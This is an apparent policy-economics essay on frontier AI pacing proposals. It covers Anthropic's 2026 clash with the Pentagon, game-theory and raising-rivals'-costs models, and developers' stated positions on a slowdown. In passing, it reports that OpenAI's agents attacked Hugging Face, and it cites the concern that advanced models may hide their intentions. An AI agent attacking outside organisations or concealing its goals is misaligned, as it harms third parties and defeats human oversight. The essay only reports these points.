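US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

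According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February 2026, with a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

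Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. A lawyer for Anthropic told the appeals court that the government usually reserves the supply-risk label for companies from countries it sees as adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

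The department understandably didn't want a supplier to have a veto over lawful military operations, and the California court agreed that it was free to buy its AI elsewhere. But the department's earlier conduct gave Anthropic little reason to expect the designation. While the same two restrictions were in force, the department had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

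The courts haven't made the position much clearer. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department made two designations under two statutes, so the company had to challenge them in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. A week later, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

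On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

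Both designations rested on laws Congress had already passed, so a statute alone doesn't give a company predictability. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the military's needs against what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported. For a company in a race, harm that its rivals don't share is the worst kind. If an official could use a pacing law to hold back one developer's models while its rivals' models went ahead, that developer would be in the same position as if it had held back alone, even though the law applied to everyone on paper. A company that sincerely wanted a universal rule would have good reason to oppose one that gave officials this much discretion.

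### How the threat of a ban makes a moderate law attractive

A company compares a proposed law with what it expects to happen otherwise, which may be worse than today's rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, has proposed a ban. The table adapts the data-centre example by replacing the strict law with a ban that reduces the return from 4 to 0. It shows the return a moderate law would have to leave before a company preferred it to risking the ban.

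| Company's position | 25% chance of a ban | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to wait a year | 14.09 | 12.73 | 11.36 |
| Must build now or never | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Has already built | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The threat of a ban should work best on companies that have already committed a lot of money. At even odds of a ban, a company that has already spent the 10 on a data centre would accept a law that left it a return of 8. That is less than the data centre cost, but the expected return from taking the gamble is no higher. A company that is still free to wait has less to fear because it would never build under either a strict law or a ban, so it cares how likely the harsh outcome is but not how harsh.

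The moderate law also has to make the ban less likely. If the law left a return of 12 but a ban remained as likely as not, the company that had already built would expect a return of 6, compared with 8 if Congress had done nothing. A moderate law might reduce the pressure for a ban by reassuring the public. But it might also set up the agency and inspections that a later ban would need.

Nobody has measured how likely the companies think a ban is. If they think it has no chance, it shouldn't affect what they support. If they take it seriously, their support for a moderate law shows that they prefer it to a gamble between no law and a ban, but they might still like having no law best. Their support also doesn't show that they prefer a joint slowdown to an open race, since a company in deadlock, which prefers the race, could back a moderate law just to avoid the risk of a ban.

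### Open-ended pauses and lasting bad rules

A pause can itself create the uncertainty. If every developer had to stop for exactly six months, the data centre's return of 16 in the example would arrive half a year late and be worth about 15.3, so a company would still build it. If there were an even chance that the pause would never end, the expected return would be worth only 7.6, and the company wouldn't build.

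Governments sometimes extend temporary bans. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, gives the example of Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later phased it out altogether. The essay argues that an AI pause would tend to continue by default, because nobody can prove that an advanced model isn't hiding its intentions. It puts the chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date, at between 10 and 50 percent. But it also lists moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted, including a 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and a 2014 one on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. A company deciding whether to support a pause would have to guess whether it would end soon or continue indefinitely, so even a company that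 favours a joint slowdown has a commercial reason to insist on an end date.

A stable rule can also be a bad one. A strict law that is certain to last is perfectly predictable, but it is worth 0 to the company, which could expect 2.73 while the question was open. The danger for the public is that a rule stops fitting the technology. Suppose Congress fixed a threshold of computing power and researchers then learned to train equally dangerous models with less. The rule would not cover those models, and companies would know exactly how to stay below the threshold. Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's decision to ask only for transparency in 2023 and 2024. He thought rules written before the risks were clear could impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers.

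As a compromise, a law could let a regulator change the limits but require it to announce each change in advance. In the data-centre example, a racing company values early notice most. But a company planning a data centre would want a year or more of notice, and a regulator that discovered a new danger might not be able to wait that long. Amodei worries that policy is already at least a year behind the technology.

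## How a rule can cost rivals more than its supporters

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs sufficiently more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Critics of the pacing proposals suspect that Anthropic is doing something similar, and their reasoning goes back to three papers from 1971 and 1983.

### Why companies ask for regulation

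Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and benefit most from it. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected companies to prefer keeping out competitors to receiving subsidies, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

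Stigler also compared the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were tighter where railroads carried freight over short distances, over which trucks competed with them best. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits. The effect of better roads also fits a public-interest explanation, since good roads can carry heavier trucks.

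An essay in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, lists overclaiming as the first of Stigler's five main weaknesses. Stigler's own evidence shows that regulation doesn't always favour the biggest companies. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. Stigler attributed this to the political influence of small companies.

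Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a dominant company gains from a measure that raises everyone's costs. If each extra unit costs its small competitors more to make, they make less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

Suppose the dominant company has half the market, and a price increase of 1 percent reduces demand by 1 percent and raises its small competitors' output by 2 percent. In the model, the price rises by half the increase in the competitors' costs. A rule that costs them $10 a unit raises the price by $5, so the dominant company gains if the rule costs it less than $5 a unit. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the company to lose money first. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard could shut out competitors at almost no cost to the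 company that wanted it.

The third paper, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explains how such a company finds allies. Bruce Yandle reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who gain customers when laws close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the same laws on moral grounds. In AI, the same executive could support a rule both on moral grounds and because it benefits their company.

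Bootleggers and Baptists both want the bars closed, but only the Baptists want the police to arrest the bootleggers. We can therefore learn more about a company from the details of a law it supports than from its support for the law's general aim.

### A compliance cost of $50 million

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.5 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 50 percent for one that takes in $100 million. If both had a 20 percent profit margin before the law, the large company's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.95 billion. The small company goes from a profit of $20 million to a loss of $30 million and probably closes.

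Even so, the large company may not gain. If it picks up all of the small company's customers, it must keep 50 cents of every dollar they spend to recover its own compliance cost. If ten companies of that size close, 5 cents is enough. The large company is therefore more likely to gain from the law when it closes many small competitors than when it closes only one.

Unlike the costs in Salop and Scheffman's main example, a fixed cost doesn't make serving another customer more expensive, so it has no direct effect on prices as long as all the companies stay in business. The large company gains only if competitors close or never start. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that traditional work on raising rivals' costs focused on costs that vary with output.

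If the law exempts companies with revenues below $500 million, the small company pays nothing, while the large one still pays $50 million and wins no customers. A company that supports this version isn't doing so to drive out existing startups.

The exemption may still protect it from growing companies. A developer just below the limit makes about $100 million in profit at the same margin. Once it crosses the limit, its profit drops to $50 million, and it needs $750 million in revenue to earn as much as before. A law could avoid this by phasing in the requirements.

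### Which companies support costly rules

The best evidence on this comes from climate policy. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) examines lobbying over a 2009 bill that would have limited American carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. The aluminium producer Alcoa supported it, while its competitor Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70 percent of its smelting. Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a utility that burned mostly coal.

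In Kennard's model, two companies make the same product, and its price rises by a third of the combined increase in their unit costs. If a rule costs one company $1 a unit and the other $4, the price rises by $1.67 and the first company gains 67 cents a unit. If the rule costs them $3 and $4, the price rises by $2.33 and both lose. A company gains only if the rule costs it less than half as much per unit as it costs its competitor.

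Foreign competition makes it harder for a company to profit from a rule that raises its domestic rival's costs more than its own. In the model, if there is one foreign competitor that the rule doesn't cover, the company profits only if its added cost is less than a third of its domestic rival's. With two such competitors, it has to be less than a quarter. An American developer would therefore need a bigger cost advantage to profit from an American rule if Chinese developers were selling to the same customers.

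To test the idea, Kennard identified 8,216 listed American companies in 276 industries. A company counted as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard estimated its competitors' costs from the share of those competitors in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. Gaps in the data reduced the two main analyses to 531 and 2,722 observations.

Only 0.8 percent of companies supported the bill in this sense. When competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation above average, support was about 70 percent more likely, or roughly 1.4 percent. The carbon intensity of a company's own location had no clear effect. Kennard warns that these are correlations, and a location is only a rough guide to what a company would have paid. The results suggest that relative costs influence which companies support a rule, but nearly all the companies with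 a cost advantage did not support the bill.

Other studies of the period fit the same pattern. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) reports that companies spent more than a billion dollars lobbying on climate issues between 2006 and 2009. It proposes that the cleanest and dirtiest companies spend more than those in between. *Who Governs Climate Change?* examined the House vote and found more support for the bill in districts with more clean-technology companies and less in districts with more carbon-intensive ones. Its statistical tests, including one based on the shale-gas boom, suggest that local business interests helped cause the difference.

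Companies can also change sides once they learn what a rule costs them and their rivals. The electricity company Xcel opposed a renewable-energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the requirement hurt its main competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. By 2007 Xcel was campaigning for a stricter requirement. In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue that studies of business lobbying have paid too little attention to such changes over several rounds of policymaking.

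### The charge that pacing is regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the companies it regulates at the public's expense. Critics who see it in the pacing proposals disagree about who would gain. David Sacks thinks the large developers would gain at the expense of startups and customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, since they are the frontier, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". He also accused them of wanting an approval process that would take precedence over product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

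In October, Sacks made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as a frontier model. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about any fixed limit. If a startup now uses a tenth of that amount and its training runs double in size every six months, it would cross the limit in about 20 months, even if it stayed far behind the frontier.

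In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), published before the dispute over pacing began, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Their firm invests in startups, so it also has a commercial interest. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that the two men supported Trump to gain access and power rather than to help startups.

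Cory Doctorow's *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) argues that a slowdown would rescue the large developers from competition with each other. He says they lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models. Since they can't make it hard for customers to switch to a competitor, they have to keep developing new models just to hold their position, and a moratorium would let them stop. A company could want this even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's leave out these savings, so they may understate how attractive a joint slowdown is to companies that care only about profit.

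Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make its competitors adopt testing and auditing that it already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and evaluators who earn much less would eventually apply for one. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row, which counts against Doctorow's claim that the large developers lose money on every customer. Even a profitable company, though, would like to spend less on its next model.

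### Size limits, liability and voluntary restraint

Defenders of the proposals can point first to the exemptions for small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenues of at least $500 million, and Amodei has cited them as examples of how to protect companies that aren't at the frontier. But according to *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), startups dispute that such limits spare them the burden. The exemptions also don't address the arguments of Doctorow and Karpf, which concern competition among companies above the limit.

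The law would also burden its supporters in some ways. Under Amodei's November outline, the government could block Anthropic's own models. Compliance would not protect the company from lawsuits, so Sacks's accusation about product liability doesn't hold, at least for this proposal. Sacks would instead rely on liability and market pressure, but a company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns, so in the worst disasters the most it could lose in a lawsuit would be far less than the harm.

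Anthropic's voluntary restraint is harder to explain as a way to raise rivals' costs, because only Anthropic bore the cost of the training delay and the 14-day wait. But a company could accept that cost to win legislators' support for a law. If the law were worth $2 billion to the company, a $100 million delay would pay off if it raised the law's chances by more than five percentage points. Sacks would prefer voluntary restraint without a law, but restraint by one company does little to slow the others. If the companies agreed among themselves to hold back, they would risk the kind of lawsuit that subscribers filed five days after Constantin's report.

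### Tests that could separate the motives

A company that supports rules in order to hurt its competitors will prefer rules that cost them more than itself. A company that fears a catastrophe should also accept rules that cost it more than its competitors, as long as they reduce the danger. The table applies this test to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | What Anthropic's support shows |
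|---|---|---|
| Compulsory embedded evaluators | Mostly developers that don't already have them | Little, since Anthropic has already committed to them |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research | Every developer, with somewhat less added delay for Anthropic | Some willingness to accept a cost |
| Capability thresholds that require matching safety | Whoever reaches them first, unless its safety work is further along | Depends on who leads and who sets the safety tests |
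| Liability for companies that comply | Any developer whose models cause harm | Evidence against a search for legal protection |
| A narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks | Customers, if companies misuse it | Little, since both motives would lead a company to ask for it |

The waiting period gives the clearest result. Anthropic already waits 14 days, so the law would add 46 to 76 days for Anthropic and 60 to 90 for a competitor with no waiting period. Anthropic's added delay would be 77 to 84 percent of the competitor's, while Kennard's two-company model requires its cost to be below 50 percent of the competitor's. Days are only a rough measure of cost, and a company that relied less on its new models for research would lose less from each day of delay. Still, if Anthropic had wanted only to burden its rivals, it could have asked for a 14-day rule, which would have added no delay for Anthropic.

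Karpf's criticism is strongest on the evaluators, where Anthropic has already accepted most of the burden. It is weaker on capability thresholds, because he describes Anthropic as winning the race, and the leader would normally reach a threshold first. But if the law adopted safety tests that Anthropic had designed for its own models, Anthropic might pass easily while its competitors waited.

Anthropic's position on the limit in the draft bill would be a simple test of Sacks's suspicion. If Sacks describes the limit correctly, it is fixed and would burden more and more startups as the frontier advanced, while making little difference to the most dangerous models. Anthropic could support a limit that rises with the frontier and give up almost nothing on safety. If it insisted on the fixed limit, Sacks's suspicion would look much better founded. The November outline covers only companies at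 or near the frontier, which is closer to what Sacks said he could accept.

Doctorow's theory needs a different test because it concerns saving money rather than gaining an advantage over competitors. Companies that wanted a slowdown to save money should oppose a requirement to use the freed computing power for safety research, such as the minimum share for safety that the AI Futures Project has proposed. Anthropic moved researchers from capabilities to safety, which fits a safety motive better than a cost-saving one because the company still has to pay them.

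A change in a company's position is weaker evidence of its motives than it seems. Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California and New York, and it now wants the government to be able to block models. Amodei attributes the change to growing danger, but Anthropic's market position has improved over the same period, so a company with commercial motives would be expected to make the same change. Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it fell behind its rivals and still supported giving the government this power.

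The hardest test of Amodei's motives would be a slowdown that let competitors catch up. He hasn't proposed one, and his plan would let companies keep their commercial advantage. That suits Anthropic's shareholders, but it also suits someone who sincerely believes that the companies trailing Anthropic are less careful. A refusal to give up the lead therefore wouldn't show whether his motive was commercial or a concern for safety.

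### Why a selfish supporter can be right about a rule

The effect of Sunday closing laws on drinking depends on what drinkers do when the bars are shut. The bootleggers' profits matter if they show that people are buying alcohol elsewhere instead, but the bootleggers' reasons for supporting the law don't change its effect. Similarly, if Gan's figures were correct, a rule that delayed the end of takeoff by 12 months would make a catastrophe much less likely, whether Amodei supported it out of fear or greed.

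A rule can both protect the public and weaken competition. The economist Sam Peltzman cites the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He also says that the American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many small banks to leave the market. Judging such a rule requires comparing the harm it prevents with the harm it causes, including higher prices and fewer new companies. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding from Stigler's work that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

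Motives matter more when the public has to rely on a company's word. Legislators who can't measure a model's danger themselves have good reason to discount its developer's claims, and to look closely at any limit, exemption or safety test the developer drafted. They have the same reason to discount the claims of investors who would lose money from a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports AI regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

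## How market position and specialisation change what a company wants

Anthropic's models led the field when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, and many of the companies that objected were behind. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) quoted the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, who saw self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". If Lescure is right, a company's rank should predict what it thinks of a rule. Rank matters, but how much depends on what the leader wins and whether the rule lets others catch up.

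### One market or several

AI companies sell different things to different buyers, so a company can do well in one segment while another leads the general rankings. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, OpenAI relies more on consumer subscriptions, and Meta depends on advertising. Robot makers need models that can control a machine, and some customers want an open-weight model that they can run on their own computers. If every customer wanted the most capable model, the company that built it could take the whole market.

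Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thinks many buyers don't need the best model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* that Nadella advises companies to ask how much intelligence a task is worth before they choose a model. He considers AI already capable enough for much office work. Companies buying AI for that work would care more about price and how well a model fits their existing software.

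But a niche is safe only until a general model does the job better. Karpf notes that Anthropic puts its potential market at $30 trillion, roughly what the United States produces in a year and far more than any one segment is worth. A single system that could do most paid office work would leave little room for specialists. How divided the market will be therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes, and executives can honestly disagree about that.

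### Less to win, less reason to race

In Gan's baseline of three companies, the prize for leading the market is worth three times each one's continuing business, *B*, which makes *π*, its share of everything at stake, one half. If the companies served separate markets, more of their income would be safe whoever led. Suppose the prize shrinks to *B*, so that *π* falls to a quarter. The hurdle that a month of delay has to clear before a racing company accepts it is then

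*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.045,

or 4.5 percent a month instead of about 8.3.

Companies slow down by much more than the hurdle falls. Gan finds that they cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 8.4 percent, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 48.7 percent. The value of a month of delay changes slowly with research, so companies have to cut research a lot before that value falls to 4.5 percent. If *π* rises to three quarters instead, they put all their computing power except the safety share into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe reaches 81 percent.

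Halving *κ*, the advantage of arriving early, lowers the hurdle as much as halving *π* does, because only their product enters the formula. When *κ* is zero, the winner is random regardless of speed, and at the other extreme the first company to arrive almost always wins. *κ* is lower when customers can easily switch to a later model, so easy switching slows the race Gan describes. Doctorow concludes the opposite, that companies without loyal customers must keep launching new models to hold on to them. They disagree because Gan treats the prize as something a company wins once, while Doctorow thinks companies have to keep winning it.

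### Less rivalry, less reason for a rule

However, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard must be higher before companies in separate markets benefit from pacing together. A rival's progress does less damage to their profits, so *β*, which measures that damage, is smaller. A smaller *β* raises the hazard threshold, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). With *α* at 0.6 and *g* at 0.5, lowering *β* from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2.

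At a hazard of 0.15, the change turns a prisoner's dilemma into deadlock. As in the earlier example, the values are for a game in which each company picks one speed and keeps it.

| Outcome | Close rivals (*β* = 0.4) | Separate markets (*β* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Free run | 4.00 | 6.67 |
| Joint slowdown | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Open race | 2.22 | 4.00 |
| Lone restraint | 1.33 | 1.82 |

The close rivals would welcome a universal rule. The companies in separate markets earn more in every outcome, but they prefer the open race to the joint slowdown.

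The upper cut-off, (1 − *g*)*α*, stays at 0.3. It determines whether a company should keep racing against a rival that always races. The rival's progress does the same damage whether or not the company races, so the cut-off doesn't depend on *β*.

The two models differ in how the industry as a whole gains from speed. In Gan's model, the prize stays the same size however fast the companies go, so hurrying benefits them as a group only by getting them paid sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow with capability, but rivalry cancels part of that growth. When rivalry weakens, progress is worth more to all the companies, so a joint slowdown costs them more.

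Gan's *π* determines how hard companies race without a rule, but doesn't change the hurdle under a universal rule, which stays at 0.25 percent a month. Fudenberg and Koh's *β* determines whether companies want the rule at all. Gan's model shows a weaker version of this effect, because a lower *π* slows the race and leaves less for a rule to improve. A rule that cut the risk to 6 percent would multiply the companies' chance of surviving takeoff by almost four when *π* is a half, but by less than two when it is a quarter. A company with a comfortable niche could therefore develop AI more carefully but also support regulation less eagerly.

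A slowdown costs a developer less if its profits don't depend on new capabilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn’t need an industry-wide slowdown*, reported Amodei's remark that companies use perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the technology's possible value. If so, a developer could grow for years by selling its existing technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, *α* and *β* would both be smaller, and halving them would halve the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile.

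### What a leader would have to give up

The companies in Gan's model are evenly matched, but the same payoff formula works for unequal ones. If one company is three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, it has a 38.5 percent chance of winning the prize, and each rival has a 30.7 percent chance. A rule that delays every company equally doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the gaps between arrival dates. The leader and its rivals should therefore agree about the rule if they agree about the danger.

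A rule that lets the followers catch up lowers the leader's expected payoff by about 7 percent and raises each follower's by about 4 percent. The leader would need a lower risk of catastrophe in return. Ignoring losses from waiting, a fall from 75 to 73 percent would be enough, and one more month of delay at full speed would achieve that. But a leader that put the risk below about 7 percent would refuse even if the rule removed the danger completely. With a 12-month lead, that threshold would be about 25 percent.

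A company's incentive to race also depends on the gap between it and its rivals, though only weakly when the gap is small. Arriving a month earlier raises the expected payoff by 2.5 percent for a company level with its rivals. A company 12 months ahead gains 2.1 percent, and its followers gain 2.3 percent each. With a three-year lead, the gains fall to 0.6 percent for the leader and 1.1 percent for each follower, because the leader has nearly won and the others have little chance. The American developers are usually only a few months apart, so they should all have almost the same incentive to race.

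A follower may race now and still want to slow down later, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. If it slowed down before it caught up, the leader would have to wait longer for it and would be less willing to wait. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told Loeve and colleagues that European companies first need to catch up. A follower in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium also catches up first, but Abbou didn't promise that European companies would slow down afterwards.

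### Diversified companies and open-weight developers

A company with a large business outside AI gains proportionally less from winning. Suppose one of Gan's three companies already owns a business worth 10*B* instead of *B*. Arriving a month earlier raises its expected payoff by only 0.45 percent, and it accepts a month's delay if that removes about 2.1 percent of the hazard, instead of 8.3 percent. It also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Diversified companies should therefore race less hard, unless AI threatens the business they already have. For example, if people ask an assistant instead of using a search engine, Google's advertising revenue also depends on who wins.

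Open-weight developers give up some control over their models in return for wide use, and earn money from hosting, support or customised versions. Slower progress at the frontier would help them catch up. But they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a law requiring developers to monitor or withdraw their models would burden them most. Ben Brooks, who runs public policy at the German company Black Forest Labs, said that separating large laboratories from newcomers by "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation near the frontier.

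These arguments give a rough prediction for each position:

| Position | Should favour | Should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A rule that delays everyone equally | A rule that lets rivals draw level |
| Close follower | A rule that binds the leader too | A rule that starts just after the leader has pulled ahead |
| Laggard | A limit on the frontier alone | A limit that applies before it has caught up |
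| Diversified company | A slower frontier, if AI adds to its existing business | Limits on using AI in its own products |
| Open-weight developer | A limit on the most capable closed models | Duties that continue after a model's release |

### Positions since September 2026

When executives took their positions, they had no binding limit on the pace of development to accept or reject, so a company could endorse the idea without giving up much. The table lists each company's position.

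| Company | Place and main income | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First; sales to businesses | Proposed pacing that preserves companies' commercial advantage |
| OpenAI | Close second; consumers and businesses | Supports pacing and compulsory national safety requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Near the top; Google's advertising and cloud services | Calls the direction correct, with details to refine |
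| xAI | Behind; part of SpaceX, with its rockets and satellites | Musk agrees on the need to pace |
| Meta | Behind; advertising | Rejects a coordinated slowdown |
| Microsoft | Behind with its own models; software and cloud services | Supports deliberate pacing and wider access to AI |
| Mistral | Behind; businesses and open-weight models | Says it will not slow down |
| Chinese developers | Months behind; varied, with many open-weight models | Would be bound only by an agreement between governments |

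Anthropic's position fits the prediction for a leader. Its plan would preserve the companies' current ranking, and it kept competing while there was no rule. *Anthropic appelle à ralentir la course à l'IA* (Imperatrice, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that a week after the essay Anthropic was considering a new model in response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, though it may look hypocritical.

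OpenAI had set out its own position days before Amodei's essay. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Lehane also wanted common testing requirements, rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI. Altman later said that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that pacing would be worth the downsides. A company close behind the leader has good reason to want a rule that also binds the leader. But OpenAI didn't say how much slower progress should be, so its support for slowing down is hard to test.

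Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details of Amodei's plan need refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Microsoft's Nadella also supported deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, but Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported that he wanted businesses to control their own data and more than a few companies to have a say in governance. These conditions suit Microsoft, which would lose little from slower frontier development if much of its customers' work needs only a good-enough model, but could lose a great deal if two or three laboratories wrote the rules.

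Mistral fits the prediction for a laggard and for an open-weight developer. It accused some incumbents of seeking regulation that favours them over competitors, and said the risks had been clear for months. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Mensch has a point about who caused the summer's incidents. But a rule limited to companies at or near the frontier, like the one Amodei outlined in November, would leave Mistral free to catch up. A laggard's commercial interest therefore doesn't explain opposition to every version of pacing.

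More surprisingly, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that it was time to accelerate only months after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company, though he supported embedded evaluators. Hugging Face hosts models that other people build, so it benefits when many developers release them, and outside evaluation of the largest laboratories does not burden it.

Chinese developers offer little evidence about how market position changes what a company wants from a pause. Amodei's plan would reach them through talks between governments, so nobody has asked them whether they would accept a limit alongside their American rivals. Their position gives them an obvious reason to favour an American slowdown that doesn't cover them.

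### Why Musk and Zuckerberg disagree

Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both run companies that trail the leaders, and both have large businesses outside AI. Musk endorsed pacing and Zuckerberg resisted it, so rank alone cannot predict both positions.

Zuckerberg argued that nobody wants an agent that doesn't do what they ask, so developers already have a strong incentive to align their models. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without first asking anyone else to do the same. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) shows him taking the same position later in the month. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar argument.

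Some of this fits Meta's interests. A company that earns its money from advertising can profit from AI without leading the field, and better models at other companies may hurt it less than they hurt OpenAI. That corresponds to a small *β*, which means the hazard must be higher before a joint slowdown benefits the company. Refusing to join also had a legal advantage. Zuckerberg cited liability and competition when he refused, and Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, observed that subscribers soon made the same argument in their lawsuit, which named four of his rivals but not Meta.

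Zuckerberg also said that Meta commits a significant majority of its computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards AI that improves itself. A common cap on the share of computing power that companies use for capability research would then restrict Meta less than a rival that uses half. If he wanted to burden the leaders, he should have welcomed such a cap. Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement in favour of tools to pace development, so views within the company differ.

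Musk's endorsement may have been motivated by the hope that slower progress at the frontier would give xAI time to catch up. He might also be worried about the technology. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, then launched xAI later that year. Fear of the technology, commercial ambition or both could explain why he joined the race after failing to get a joint pause.

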